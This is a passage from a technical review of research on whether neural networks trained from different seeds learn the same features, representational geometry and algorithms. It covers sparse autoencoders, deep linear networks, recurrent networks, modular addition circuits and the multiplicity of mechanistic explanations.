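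For Gemini, the percentage of features that match falls as the dictionaries grow, but the number that match rises from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856. Larger dictionaries contain more features that recur across seeds and also more that depend on the seed, so the falling percentages are weaker evidence against atomic features than they seem. Dictionary size may not explain the whole drop, because the largest of the three also allowed 64 active features where the others allowed 32, and Paulo and Belrose had found that allowing more active features alone reduces overlap.

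A feature's frequency seems to matter as the theory predicts. In most of the Gemini dictionaries with more than 16,000 features, a feature that also appeared in every larger dictionary had about an 80% chance of being more common than one that did not. Paulo and Belrose's results fit the prediction less well, since many of their unshared features fired more often than the shared ones.

These match rates also limit what autoencoders can reveal about retrained language models. Two autoencoders trained on the same model can share only 30% or 42% of their features, so a similar figure for two retrained models would not show that the models differ. One would first have to know how much of the disagreement comes from the autoencoders. Agreement is also hard to interpret. Common features may recur because the model is built from them, as Peng and colleagues propose, or because any sparse dictionary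 will capture the most frequent patterns in the data first.

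## When training forces the same representation and when it does not

Retrained networks often arrange their inputs in similar ways even when few of their units match. Deep linear networks show when this has to happen, because we can write down all their solutions. These networks have no nonlinear function between layers, so a two-layer network's output is $\hat{y} = W_2W_1x$. A single matrix could compute the same output, but the two-layer network has a hidden layer, and many pairs of $W_1$ and $W_2$ have the same product.

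### Every solution to a linear task

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied how these networks learn which features things have. Their smallest example has four items (a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose) and seven features. All four items share one feature, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one of its own. The input has one entry per item, and the output should list the item's features.

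The singular value decomposition factors the map from items to features as $USV^\top$. Each column of $V$ is a pattern across the items, the matching column of $U$ gives the features that go with it, and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the strengths $s_k$ of the patterns. If a feature is coded as 1 when present, the strengths are $\sqrt7$ for what all the items share, $\sqrt3$ for animals against plants, and 1 each for canary against salmon and oak against rose.

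Suppose the hidden layer has four units. $W_1$ must then be invertible, and one can define $Q = W_1VS^{-1/2}$. Solving for the two weight matrices gives

$$W_1 = Q\sqrt{S}\,V^\top, \qquad W_2 = U\sqrt{S}\,Q^{-1}$$

Every solution has this form, and every invertible $Q$ gives a solution, because $Q$ and its inverse cancel in the product. So $Q$ has no effect on the outputs, but it does affect the hidden vectors, whose inner products are

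$$h_i \cdot h_j = x_i^\top V\sqrt{S}\,(Q^\top Q)\,\sqrt{S}\,V^\top x_j$$

If $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix and $Q$ cancels. Two networks related by such a $Q$ can have different activations in every unit but exactly the same distances between hidden vectors. If $Q$ stretches some directions more than others, the distances change.

When $Q$ is a rotation, the squared distance between canary and salmon is 2, and between canary and oak it is $1+\sqrt3$, or about 2.73. If $Q$ instead halves the animals-against-plants direction, $W_2$ undoes this by doubling it, so the network still gets every feature right. But the squared distance between canary and oak falls to $1+\sqrt3/4$, or about 1.43, which puts the canary closer to the oak than to the salmon.

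This second solution needs larger weights. With $G = Q^\top Q$, the sum of all the squared weights is

$$\|W_1\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2 = \sum_k s_k\left(G_{kk} + (G^{-1})_{kk}\right)$$

Since $(G^{-1})_{kk}$ is at least $1/G_{kk}$, and a positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, the sum is at least $2\sum_k s_k$. It reaches this minimum only if $G$ is the identity, so the solutions with the smallest weights are exactly those where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. Saxe and colleagues prove the same result with Lagrange multipliers. For the four items the minimum is about 12.8, and halving one direction raises the sum to 16.7.

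### Small and large starting weights

Gradient descent can end up close to the smallest weights even without a penalty on large ones. Take one pattern of strength $s$, and let $c$ be the strength with which $W_1$ passes it to the hidden layer and $d$ the strength with which $W_2$ passes it on. If learning is slow, the inputs are uncorrelated and the patterns do not interfere with each other, then

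$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s - cd), \qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s - cd)$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. Multiplying the first equation by $c$ and the second by $d$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so $c^2 - d^2$ never changes. Training stops when $cd = s$. If $c$ and $d$ both start near zero, they must both end near $\sqrt{s}$, as in the smallest-weight solution. If they start out large and unequal, the imbalance remains, and with it the stretching.

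Saxe and colleagues tested this by training four networks with 32 hidden units on the four items for a thousand epochs. Two started with random weights on a scale of 0.0002. Their hidden units ended up responding differently, but their matrices of inner products were nearly identical. The other two started with weights on a scale of 1. They learned the same map from items to features, but their unit responses and inner products both differed.

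With the smallest weights, the hidden layer's geometry also reflects the network's behaviour. The matrix of similarities between the outputs is the square of the matrix for the hidden layer, so the outputs show the same categories more sharply. Neuroscientists have found similar geometries in humans and monkeys. Saxe and colleagues speculate that the brains of both may have found nearly optimal solutions to similar tasks, but add that their result "by no means proves" this. The proof covers linear networks, and the simulation compared only two networks at each scale.

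### Which solutions reflect the task

Small weights are one of several properties that training might favour. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every two-layer linear network that reaches the lowest possible training error, for any training data and any hidden layer that is not a bottleneck. The extra generality matters because real inputs vary in ways that are irrelevant to the task. A network may carry this variation into its hidden layer, provided that $W_2$ can cancel it, and $W_1$ can map input directions that never occur in training in any way.

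Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of solution, each defined by what it keeps as small as possible.

| Type of solution | What is as small as possible | Hidden geometry |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The overall map $W_2W_1$ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activations and $W_2$ | Unique, and follows the desired outputs |
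| Minimum weight-norm | $W_1$ and $W_2$ | Unique, and combines the structure of inputs and outputs |

To show how much freedom the first two types allow, they chose weights that arranged the hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant, and the network still perfectly solved a task about items in a hierarchy. In the last two types, the training data determine all the inner products, leaving only a rotation or reflection to chance. The two unique geometries differ unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so two networks that compute the same function can have different representations even when both have a task-specific geometry.

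Good performance on new data cannot determine which of these geometries a network learns, because performance depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. Input noise adds an error proportional to $\|W_2W_1\|_F^2$, in which $Q$ cancels, so it favours least-squares solutions but does not constrain their hidden geometry either.

Noise in the weights does make a difference. A random error in $W_2$ does damage in proportion to the hidden activations it multiplies, and $W_2$ magnifies a random error in $W_1$. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error therefore grows with

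$$\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2$$

where $X$ holds the training inputs. The solutions that minimise this sum are the minimum representation-norm solutions, so a network that has to tolerate errors in its own weights must have a geometry that reflects the task. A penalty on large weights selects the minimum weight-norm solutions instead.

Comparisons between networks can be misleading if they ignore these types of solution. Braun and colleagues took random walks among solutions of one type and used linear regression to measure how well one hidden layer predicted another. The result depended more on the types of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. Correlations between inner products, a close relative of Laakso and Cottrell's measure, fluctuated unpredictably whenever a least-squares solution was involved. The analysis does not show which type a training run will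 reach. Predicting that requires results on starting weights, such as those of Saxe and colleagues.

### What carries over to nonlinear networks

Nobody has a complete list of solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues started from trained ones and changed them. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST from small starting weights, which gave it a geometry that reflected the digit classes. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training pictures formed an image of two elephants, while every predicted label on the training set stayed the same. The exact outputs could change, so this experiment allows more freedom than the linear theory does.

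A stricter test on eight trained networks used only changes that preserve the outputs exactly: rescaling units, adding units with no outgoing weights, or copying units and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. All three changes made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights. Copying increased this sensitivity the least because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. These results agree with the linear result.

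Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, find that a broad class of symmetries affects representations only by adding, duplicating or scaling features. They use this to split a network's geometry into an essential part and an auxiliary part. For example, duplicating the second hidden unit of the exclusive-or network A and halving the outgoing weights of both copies leaves A's outputs unchanged, but increases the distance between the points for 01 and 11 from 1 to $\sqrt2$.

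Removing redundant features would not make A and B alike, since they solve the task with different hidden features. Whether a penalty on large weights favours one of them depends on the kind of unit. With ReLUs, A can use the hidden units $\max(0, x_1+x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$ with outgoing weights 1 and −2. B can use $\max(0, x_1-x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2-x_1)$ with outgoing weights of 1. If each unit is rescaled to minimise the sum of squared weights, excluding biases, that sum is about 8.5 for A and 5.7 for B. The penalty would favour B, but a run that has reached A may have no downhill path to B. Two-layer linear networks with enough hidden units don't have this problem, because all their local minima are global.

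### Harder tasks in recurrent networks

In 2024, the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle: the harder a task, the fewer solutions it has, and the more alike any two of them are likely to be. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested it on 3,400 networks. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and feeds its hidden state back into itself:

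$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

Each network learned one of four tasks. The flip-flop task required remembering the last non-zero signal on each of several channels, and delayed discrimination required comparing two pulses 5 to 20 steps apart. The other two tasks were to generate a sine wave of a requested frequency and to keep track of a position from speed and direction. In the standard setting, Huang and colleagues trained 50 networks of 128 units per task from different starting weights. They stopped each run shortly after its mean squared error fell to a fixed threshold, between 0.001 and 0.05 depending on the task, so that the networks being compared had learned about equally well.

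They compared the networks in three ways:

- **Behaviour.** They doubled the delay in delayed discrimination, or the length of the whole trial in the other tasks, and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.
- **Dynamics.** For each network they fitted a matrix $A$ that predicts the next step of its activity, after expanding the activity into more dimensions. The distance between two networks is the smallest value of $\|A_x - CA_yC^{-1}\|_F$ over all rotations and reflections $C$.
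- **Weights.** They reordered the units of one network to bring its recurrent weights as close as possible to the other's, and measured the distance that remained.

Adding channels, lengthening the delay, and requiring the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign each made a task harder. With each change, the networks' dynamics and their behaviour on longer sequences became more alike, while their weights became less alike.

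In a summary of the study with the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) suggest that harder tasks make networks rely less on their initial random features, so the networks move further from their starting weights, and in different directions. To check this, the researchers varied the strength of feature learning directly and also tried different widths and penalties.

| Change | Behaviour on longer sequences | Dynamics | Weights |
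|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Stronger feature learning | Less alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Wider network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank solutions | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The second row shows that networks with similar dynamics can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Huang and Rajan speculate that networks with strong feature learning may fit the training task too closely.

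The evidence about dynamics is stronger than the evidence about weights. The weight measure counts sign flips of tanh units as differences, although they don't change what the network computes. The measured distance also grows if the weights get larger, which could happen when networks move further from their initialisation. When Huang and colleagues compared the geometry of representations using a variant of CCA, the four factors did not have the same effects as they had on dynamics.

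Some of the agreement may also come from training rather than the task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* showed in 2021 that networks with identical settings can find qualitatively different solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to find more of them, which penalises each new network if a linear map can predict its activity from that of earlier ones. Recurrent networks trained on classic neuroscience tasks usually store information in stable or slowly changing states, but the networks found this way solved the tasks without doing so. A few even did better in difficult conditions outside the training range. The tasks evidently allow these solutions, but ordinary training tends not to find them.

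### Contravariance theory

The linear theory can explain why distances agree, but not why single units should, since $Q$ can be any rotation. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that nonlinear units remove this freedom. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a shift turns the values of one into those of the other. The layers are strongly aligned if each unit in one corresponds to a single unit in the other, up to scale.

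Suppose a network has two ReLU units whose weighted sums before the ReLU are $z_1$ and $z_2$. As the input varies, the values in the next layer bend wherever $z_1$ or $z_2$ crosses zero. If a second network has the same information along axes turned by 45 degrees, its next layer bends where $z_1+z_2$ or $z_1-z_2$ crosses zero. No reversible linear map can move a bend or smooth it out, so the next layers of the two networks cannot be weakly aligned. Therefore, if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, their bends must coincide, and so must the units that cause them.

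This applies only to units that the task uses. A unit is used if its sum crosses zero on the task's inputs and the next layer responds to it. If a layer has $d$ units and a network of this design needs a minimum of $m$ used units to solve the task, then the share of units with an exact partner in the other network is at least $m/d$. Yamins and Nayebi count a task as hard if it makes $m$ large.

A second theorem requires weak alignment only at the last layer compared. It also requires each layer in both networks to be minimal, roughly in the sense that no unit duplicates what others do. Under these conditions, all the earlier layers are strongly aligned, except for a set of parameters with measure zero, which a random choice would practically never hit. Yamins and Nayebi call this matching, which proceeds backwards one layer at a time, "zippering". They conclude that, for minimal solutions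 to hard enough tasks, similar representations in artificial networks and brains are probably "mathematically inevitable".

Their main evidence about seeds comes from networks similar to AlexNet, an early image classifier. Before each nonlinearity, a linear map predicts one run's values from another's quite well. The prediction is much worse after the nonlinearity and improves again at the next layer. This fits the theory, since a nonlinearity that the task uses should make misaligned runs differ more, but it doesn't test whether the networks are minimal.

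The theorems are a real advance on the informal principle, but the step from them to ordinary training is weak in several places. Solving the same task does not make two last layers weakly aligned. A classifier's labels say which class should get the highest score, not what all the scores should be, and retrained classifiers don't even give every picture the same label. Yamins and Nayebi have a version of the theorem that allows for error. If $e$ is the mismatch at layer $s$, and $L_\ell$ limits how much the error can grow from one layer to the one before it, the share of units at layer $r$ that match with accuracy $\theta$ is at least

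$$1 - \frac{e^2\prod_{\ell=r}^{s-1}L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2 d_r}$$

They have not calculated the constants. Suppose that $e^2/d_r$ is 0.001, each $L_\ell$ is 2 and the required accuracy is 0.9. One layer back, at least 60% of the units must match. Two layers back, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee that any units match.

The assumption of minimality is also untested. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large models keep improving as they grow, so the added units must be useful. That is plausible, but a unit can be useful without being necessary to every solution. For transformers, they expect strong alignment in the feed-forward layers and attention heads but not in the residual stream, but Gurnee and colleagues found few universal neurons in GPT-2's feed-forward layers. Even allowing for their strict test, this suggests that these models fall well short of the theorem's conditions.

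Yamins and Nayebi cite the study by Huang and colleagues in support, and attribute the growing differences in weights to reordered, rescaled, redundant or unused units. But the weight measure already allows for reordering, and rescaling a tanh unit changes its output. If redundant or unused units explain the differences, the networks were not minimal. The study supports the informal principle, at least for dynamics, more than the theorems.

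The exceptions of measure zero may matter too. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why training should favour them, but acknowledge that trained parameters are far from a uniform random sample. Training can favour such a set. In deep linear networks, gradient descent from small starting weights leads almost exactly to rotations, which have measure zero among the invertible matrices.

Two networks whose units match perfectly may still have different distances, because one may contain more copies of a unit than the other. Yamins and Nayebi therefore adopt Theiss and colleagues' division and propose removing the redundant part before comparing geometries.

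Kornblith and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both found that wider networks agree more. Minimality can't explain this, since extra width leaves more room for redundant units. Guth and colleagues' rainbow model explains it better, since averaging over more units reduces the effect of the seed.

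## Whether retrained networks learn the same algorithm

Two networks can have similar activations without following the same steps, and for most tasks nobody can write the steps down. Addition modulo $p$ is an exception. The sum of $a$ and $b$ modulo $p$ is the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. Clocks add hours modulo 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Exclusive-or is addition modulo 2. Small networks can learn addition modulo $p$ perfectly, and researchers have found formulas for much of what happens inside them.

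The networks usually learn a vector, called an embedding, for each number from 0 to $p-1$. Given a pair $(a, b)$, a network computes a score for every possible answer $c$ and outputs the one with the highest score.

### Numbers as angles

A network can add modulo $p$ by treating numbers as angles. It places $a$ on a circle at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi ka}{p},\ \sin\frac{2\pi ka}{p}\right)$$

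where $k$ is a whole number, the frequency. It does the same with $b$, combines the two angles, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The right answer scores 1. If $p$ is prime and $k$ is between 1 and $p-1$, every other answer scores less.

If $p = 7$, $a = 2$ and $b = 4$, the answer is 6. With $k = 1$, the number 2 is 2/7 of the way round the circle and 4 is 4/7 of the way round, so their angles add up to 6/7 of a turn, which is the position of 6. With $k = 3$, the number 2 is at 6/7 and 4 is at 12/7, which is the same position as 5/7. These angles add up to 11/7, which is the same position as 4/7. The number 6 is also there, because 18/7 is two full turns plus 4/7.

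| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with $k=1$ | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Score with $k=3$ | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 |
| Sum of both | −0.28 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −1.12 | 0.40 | −0.28 | 2 |

The scores for both frequencies peak at 6, but the next-highest scores are at 0 and 5 for $k=1$, and at 1 and 4 for $k=3$. Adding the scores for the two frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the next best from 0.38 to 1.60. Trained networks usually combine several frequencies in this way.

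When $p$ is prime, the task doesn't favour any one frequency. If $a+b=c$, then $3a+3b=3c$, so renaming every number $x$ as $3x$ turns a working network with $k=1$ into a working network with $k=3$. The renamed network still gets every sum right, but the scores of wrong answers change, so the renaming isn't a symmetry in the strict sense.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on addition modulo $p = 113$ with four seeds. Frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ give the same scores, so there are 56 distinct frequencies to choose from. Across this task and six related ones, the choice generally varied with the seed.

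The frequency also changes the representational geometry. For $p=7$, the numbers 0 and 1 are neighbours on the circle with $k=1$ but almost opposite each other with $k=3$. Numbers that differ by 1, 2 or 3 are 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95 apart with $k=1$, and 1.95, 0.87 and 1.56 apart with $k=3$. Laakso and Cottrell's correlation between these two lists of distances is −0.5. If one network uses only $k=1$ and another uses only $k=3$, they are therefore dissimilar by this measure, although both follow the same procedure.

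### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also differ in how they combine the two points. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two procedures found in small transformers trained on addition modulo 59.

The clock procedure, which Neel Nanda and others had found earlier, adds the angles. Since $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$, this requires multiplying the coordinates of one point by those of the other. A transformer can do this multiplication because attention multiplies activations by each other, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies them only by fixed weights.

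The pizza procedure averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\left(\cos\frac{\pi k(a+b)}{p},\ \sin\frac{\pi k(a+b)}{p}\right)$$

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc like a pizza. Midpoints on opposite sides of the centre can belong to the same sum, so the network needs absolute values. Two ReLU units can provide these, since $|z| = \max(0,z) + \max(0,-z)$. With the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$, the final score is roughly

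$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first shrinks the pizza's score for some pairs. With $p=7$ and $k=1$, the clock gives the answer 6 a score of 1 for 3+3, 2+4 and 1+5, whereas the pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively. With $k=3$, the pizza's score for 1+5 is 0.62, so a second frequency can help with pairs that score low at the first frequency.

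Zhong and colleagues built a test on this distinction. They measure how much the scores of the right answers vary among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, and divide by how much they vary overall. The result, which they call distance irrelevance, is near 0 if $a-b$ largely determines the score. It was 0.17 for their example pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network. A supporting test compares how the scores respond to small changes in the embedding of $a$ and in that of $b$. The responses should be alike if the network averages the embeddings, but not if it multiplies them. Their similarity was 99.37% for the pizza network and 33.36% for the clock network.

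The network's design strongly affected which procedure it learned. The pizza network had constant attention, which can't multiply activations, and the clock network had ordinary attention. When Zhong and colleagues mixed the two and raised the share of ordinary attention, networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched, perhaps because width makes the non-attention layers more capable.

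Retrained networks have the same design, so they probably differ mostly in their frequencies, though near the boundary between the clock and pizza algorithms, the seed could also determine which one a network learns. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks are hybrids that use the clock algorithm for some frequencies and the pizza algorithm for others.

The two formulas also leave many networks unexplained. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left most of the analysis of these networks for later.

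### From sums to permutations

The integers modulo $p$ form a group under addition, meaning a set whose elements can be combined and undone according to a few simple rules. Another group is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five things, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues proposed a single method by which networks could combine elements in any finite group.

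Their method relies on a representation in the mathematical sense, which assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each element $g$ so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each answer $c$ by the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$. If $c = ab$, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For addition modulo $p$, the matrices are rotations by $2\pi ka/p$ and the trace is $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, so the clock is a special case and choosing a frequency means choosing a representation.

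Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups and found that this family of solutions described all of them, but which solution in the family a network learned depended on the seed. Over 50 seeds on $S_5$, most networks learned a one-dimensional representation that records whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, and many learned a particular four-dimensional one. Three others appeared less often, and a six-dimensional one never appeared. The number of representations each network learned also varied. The researchers call this evidence for *weak* universality, meaning shared principles, and against *strong* universality, meaning the same features and circuits in every run.

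Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up on $S_5$ and on $S_6$, the rearrangements of six things, and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. A subgroup is a group contained in another group, such as the 24 rearrangements in $S_5$ that leave the last item where it is. Combining each of these with the same further rearrangement gives a coset, such as the 24 rearrangements that put the first item last. Stander and colleagues found that most units respond only to which coset each input belongs to.

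In their example, a unit takes a value of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on the first input's coset and adds a similar value for the second input's coset. The sum is zero exactly when the combined rearrangement lies in a particular coset. Without any matrix multiplication, each such unit helps to establish whether a given item ends up in a given place, and 25 facts of this kind identify any rearrangement of five items.

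Their evidence came from 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$. More than 99% of the units showed some concentration on cosets, and removing the others left accuracy on $S_5$ unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks. They also tested their description by changing the networks. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while flipping both left it perfect, because two values that cancel still cancel when both signs are reversed. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss, as it should if the units are testing for zero, since a ReLU outputs zero for negative numbers as well as for zero.

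These results are stronger evidence of how the networks work than Chughtai and colleagues' results. Chughtai and colleagues showed that the trace formula fits the scores well and that one can recover the matrix $\rho(ab)$ from the activations. But Stander and colleagues prove that the number of cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share correlates with the trace, so a network that only tracks cosets would produce similar scores. The activations could also contain enough information to recover the matrix even if the network didn't multiply matrices to get it.

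The choice of description also affects how different the seeds look. Stander and colleagues found that circuits for one subgroup, the ten symmetries of a pentagon, appeared under different representations in different runs. The matrix method treats these as different circuits, but in terms of cosets they do the same thing.

### One algorithm behind the variants

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock, pizza and coset circuits all follow one template. They compare this template to a search method that programmers can implement with different data structures.

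Their template is the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, and the two cosets have one number in common. A prime modulus lacks the factors this method needs, but a network can do something similar with arcs of a circle. For $p=7$, a unit with $k=1$ might respond when the answer is 5, 6 or 0, which are neighbours on its circle. On the circle for $k=3$, the neighbours of 6 are 1 and 4, so another unit might respond when the answer is 1, 6 or 4. Only 6 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets.

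They prove that a few random frequencies are enough. Let $n$ be the modulus and $m$ the number of frequencies. If

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

then, with probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$. For $n=59$, five frequencies give a 90% chance of a margin above a tenth of the top score. For a modulus ten times as large, seven do. The number of frequencies in their trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

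Replacing the first-layer units with fitted sine waves left accuracy at 100% across a wide range of network designs and training settings. For modulus 66, which is not prime, networks more often learned frequencies that give exact cosets. This suggests that the seed's choice of frequencies is arbitrary only when the frequencies are equivalent for the task.

The template predicts how many frequencies a network needs, but networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn every available frequency, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. The template is also too general to specify how a network combines its two inputs, which was the whole difference between the clock and pizza algorithms. Its extension to all groups is a conjecture that the results on permutations support but do not prove.

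In a later paper, several of the same researchers argue that the clock and the pizza are not even different implementations. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, start from the finding that a unit in the first layer after the embeddings and any attention computes approximately

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi ka}{p}+\phi\right) + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi kb}{p}+\psi\right)$$

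before its ReLU. If $\phi = \psi$ in every unit with frequency $k$, each unit's value is a weighted sum of the midpoint's two coordinates, so together these units trace out the pizza's disc. If $\phi$ and $\psi$ are unrelated, the units preserve the positions of $a$ and $b$ separately, which gives a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case gives the clock's sum of angles.

They then downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance among units that shared a frequency, and the points formed a disc. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ followed nearly the same distribution with ordinary attention as with constant attention. Only networks that received the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ side by side, instead of added together or mixed by attention, formed a torus.

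This is good evidence that ordinary attention does not produce a pure clock, but weaker evidence that all these networks use the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had measured a large difference in how the two kinds of network score their answers, and networks with a similar shape in one layer can still differ in later steps.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues include the torus networks in the same family because a linear map flattens a torus into a disc. The disc puts $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$ at the same point while the torus keeps them apart, just as A's hidden layer merges the inputs 01 and 10 and B's does not. Calling the disc and the torus one algorithm treats that difference as unimportant. These experiments all used the modulus 59, so it would also help if researchers outside this group repeated them with other moduli.

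### Many explanations of a single network

So far, researchers have assumed that each network has one algorithm, even if they disagreed about which one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could check nearly every candidate explanation.

A blog post about their work, *Paper Spotlight* (2025), gives a handmade example. With the step function from the earlier exclusive-or networks, it becomes:

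- **Network C:** $h_1 = \text{step}(x_1 - 0.5)$, $h_2 = \text{step}(x_2 - 0.5)$, $h_3 = \text{step}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$, $y = \text{step}(h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3 - 0.5)$

| Input | Hidden state of C | $h_1-h_3$ | $h_2-h_3$ | $1-h_3$ | $h_1+h_2-h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

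One can read $h_1 - h_3$ as "only the first input is on" and $h_2 - h_3$ as "only the second input is on". The output unit fires if either is true, which is B's algorithm. One can also read $1-h_3$ as "not both inputs are on" and $h_1+h_2-h_3$ as "at least one input is on". The output unit fires if both are true, which is A's algorithm. Both readings fit the same weights because the output unit's weighted sum is the same either way.

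Intervening on the hidden units does not help us choose between the two readings. Setting both quantities in the first reading to 1, which no input can do, makes the output 1, as "either" requires. Setting both quantities in the second reading to 0 makes the output 0, as "both" requires.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on exclusive-or and applied two common methods of explanation. One method first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives every right answer when the rest is removed, and then assigns each of the circuit's units a logic gate that fits its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 ways to assign the gates in each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

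The other method starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for units that hold its intermediate values. Researchers test a match by giving those units the activations they would have for a different input and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Testing only two candidate algorithms produced 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

They repeated this with different seeds, with several logic gates as tasks, and with two to five units per hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 with the other method. No network had exactly one explanation under the circuit method, and fewer than 2% did under the other. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s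 from 1s, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

These totals overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network can contain a working circuit and a spare. Showing that a part can perform the task alone doesn't show that the network relies on it. The different gate assignments for one circuit are harder to dismiss, because they give conflicting accounts of what the same units do.

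C illustrates that disagreement, but it would not count as a case under their intervention test. The test requires separate units for different intermediate values, and both readings of C use $h_3$ twice.

### Whether there has to be one explanation

The most permissive response that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to accept many explanations, provided each lets people predict and control the network. Physicists similarly accept both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions. *Paper Spotlight* goes further and concludes that whether there is a true mechanism is "subjective". That doesn't follow from the example, because the activations rule out some explanations even when they allow more than one. No one can read A as following B's algorithm, since A's hidden layer doesn't distinguish 01 from 10.

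Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They also doubt that using one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They think it more promising to require that an explanation cover all of a network's states or give a causal reason for leaving some out.

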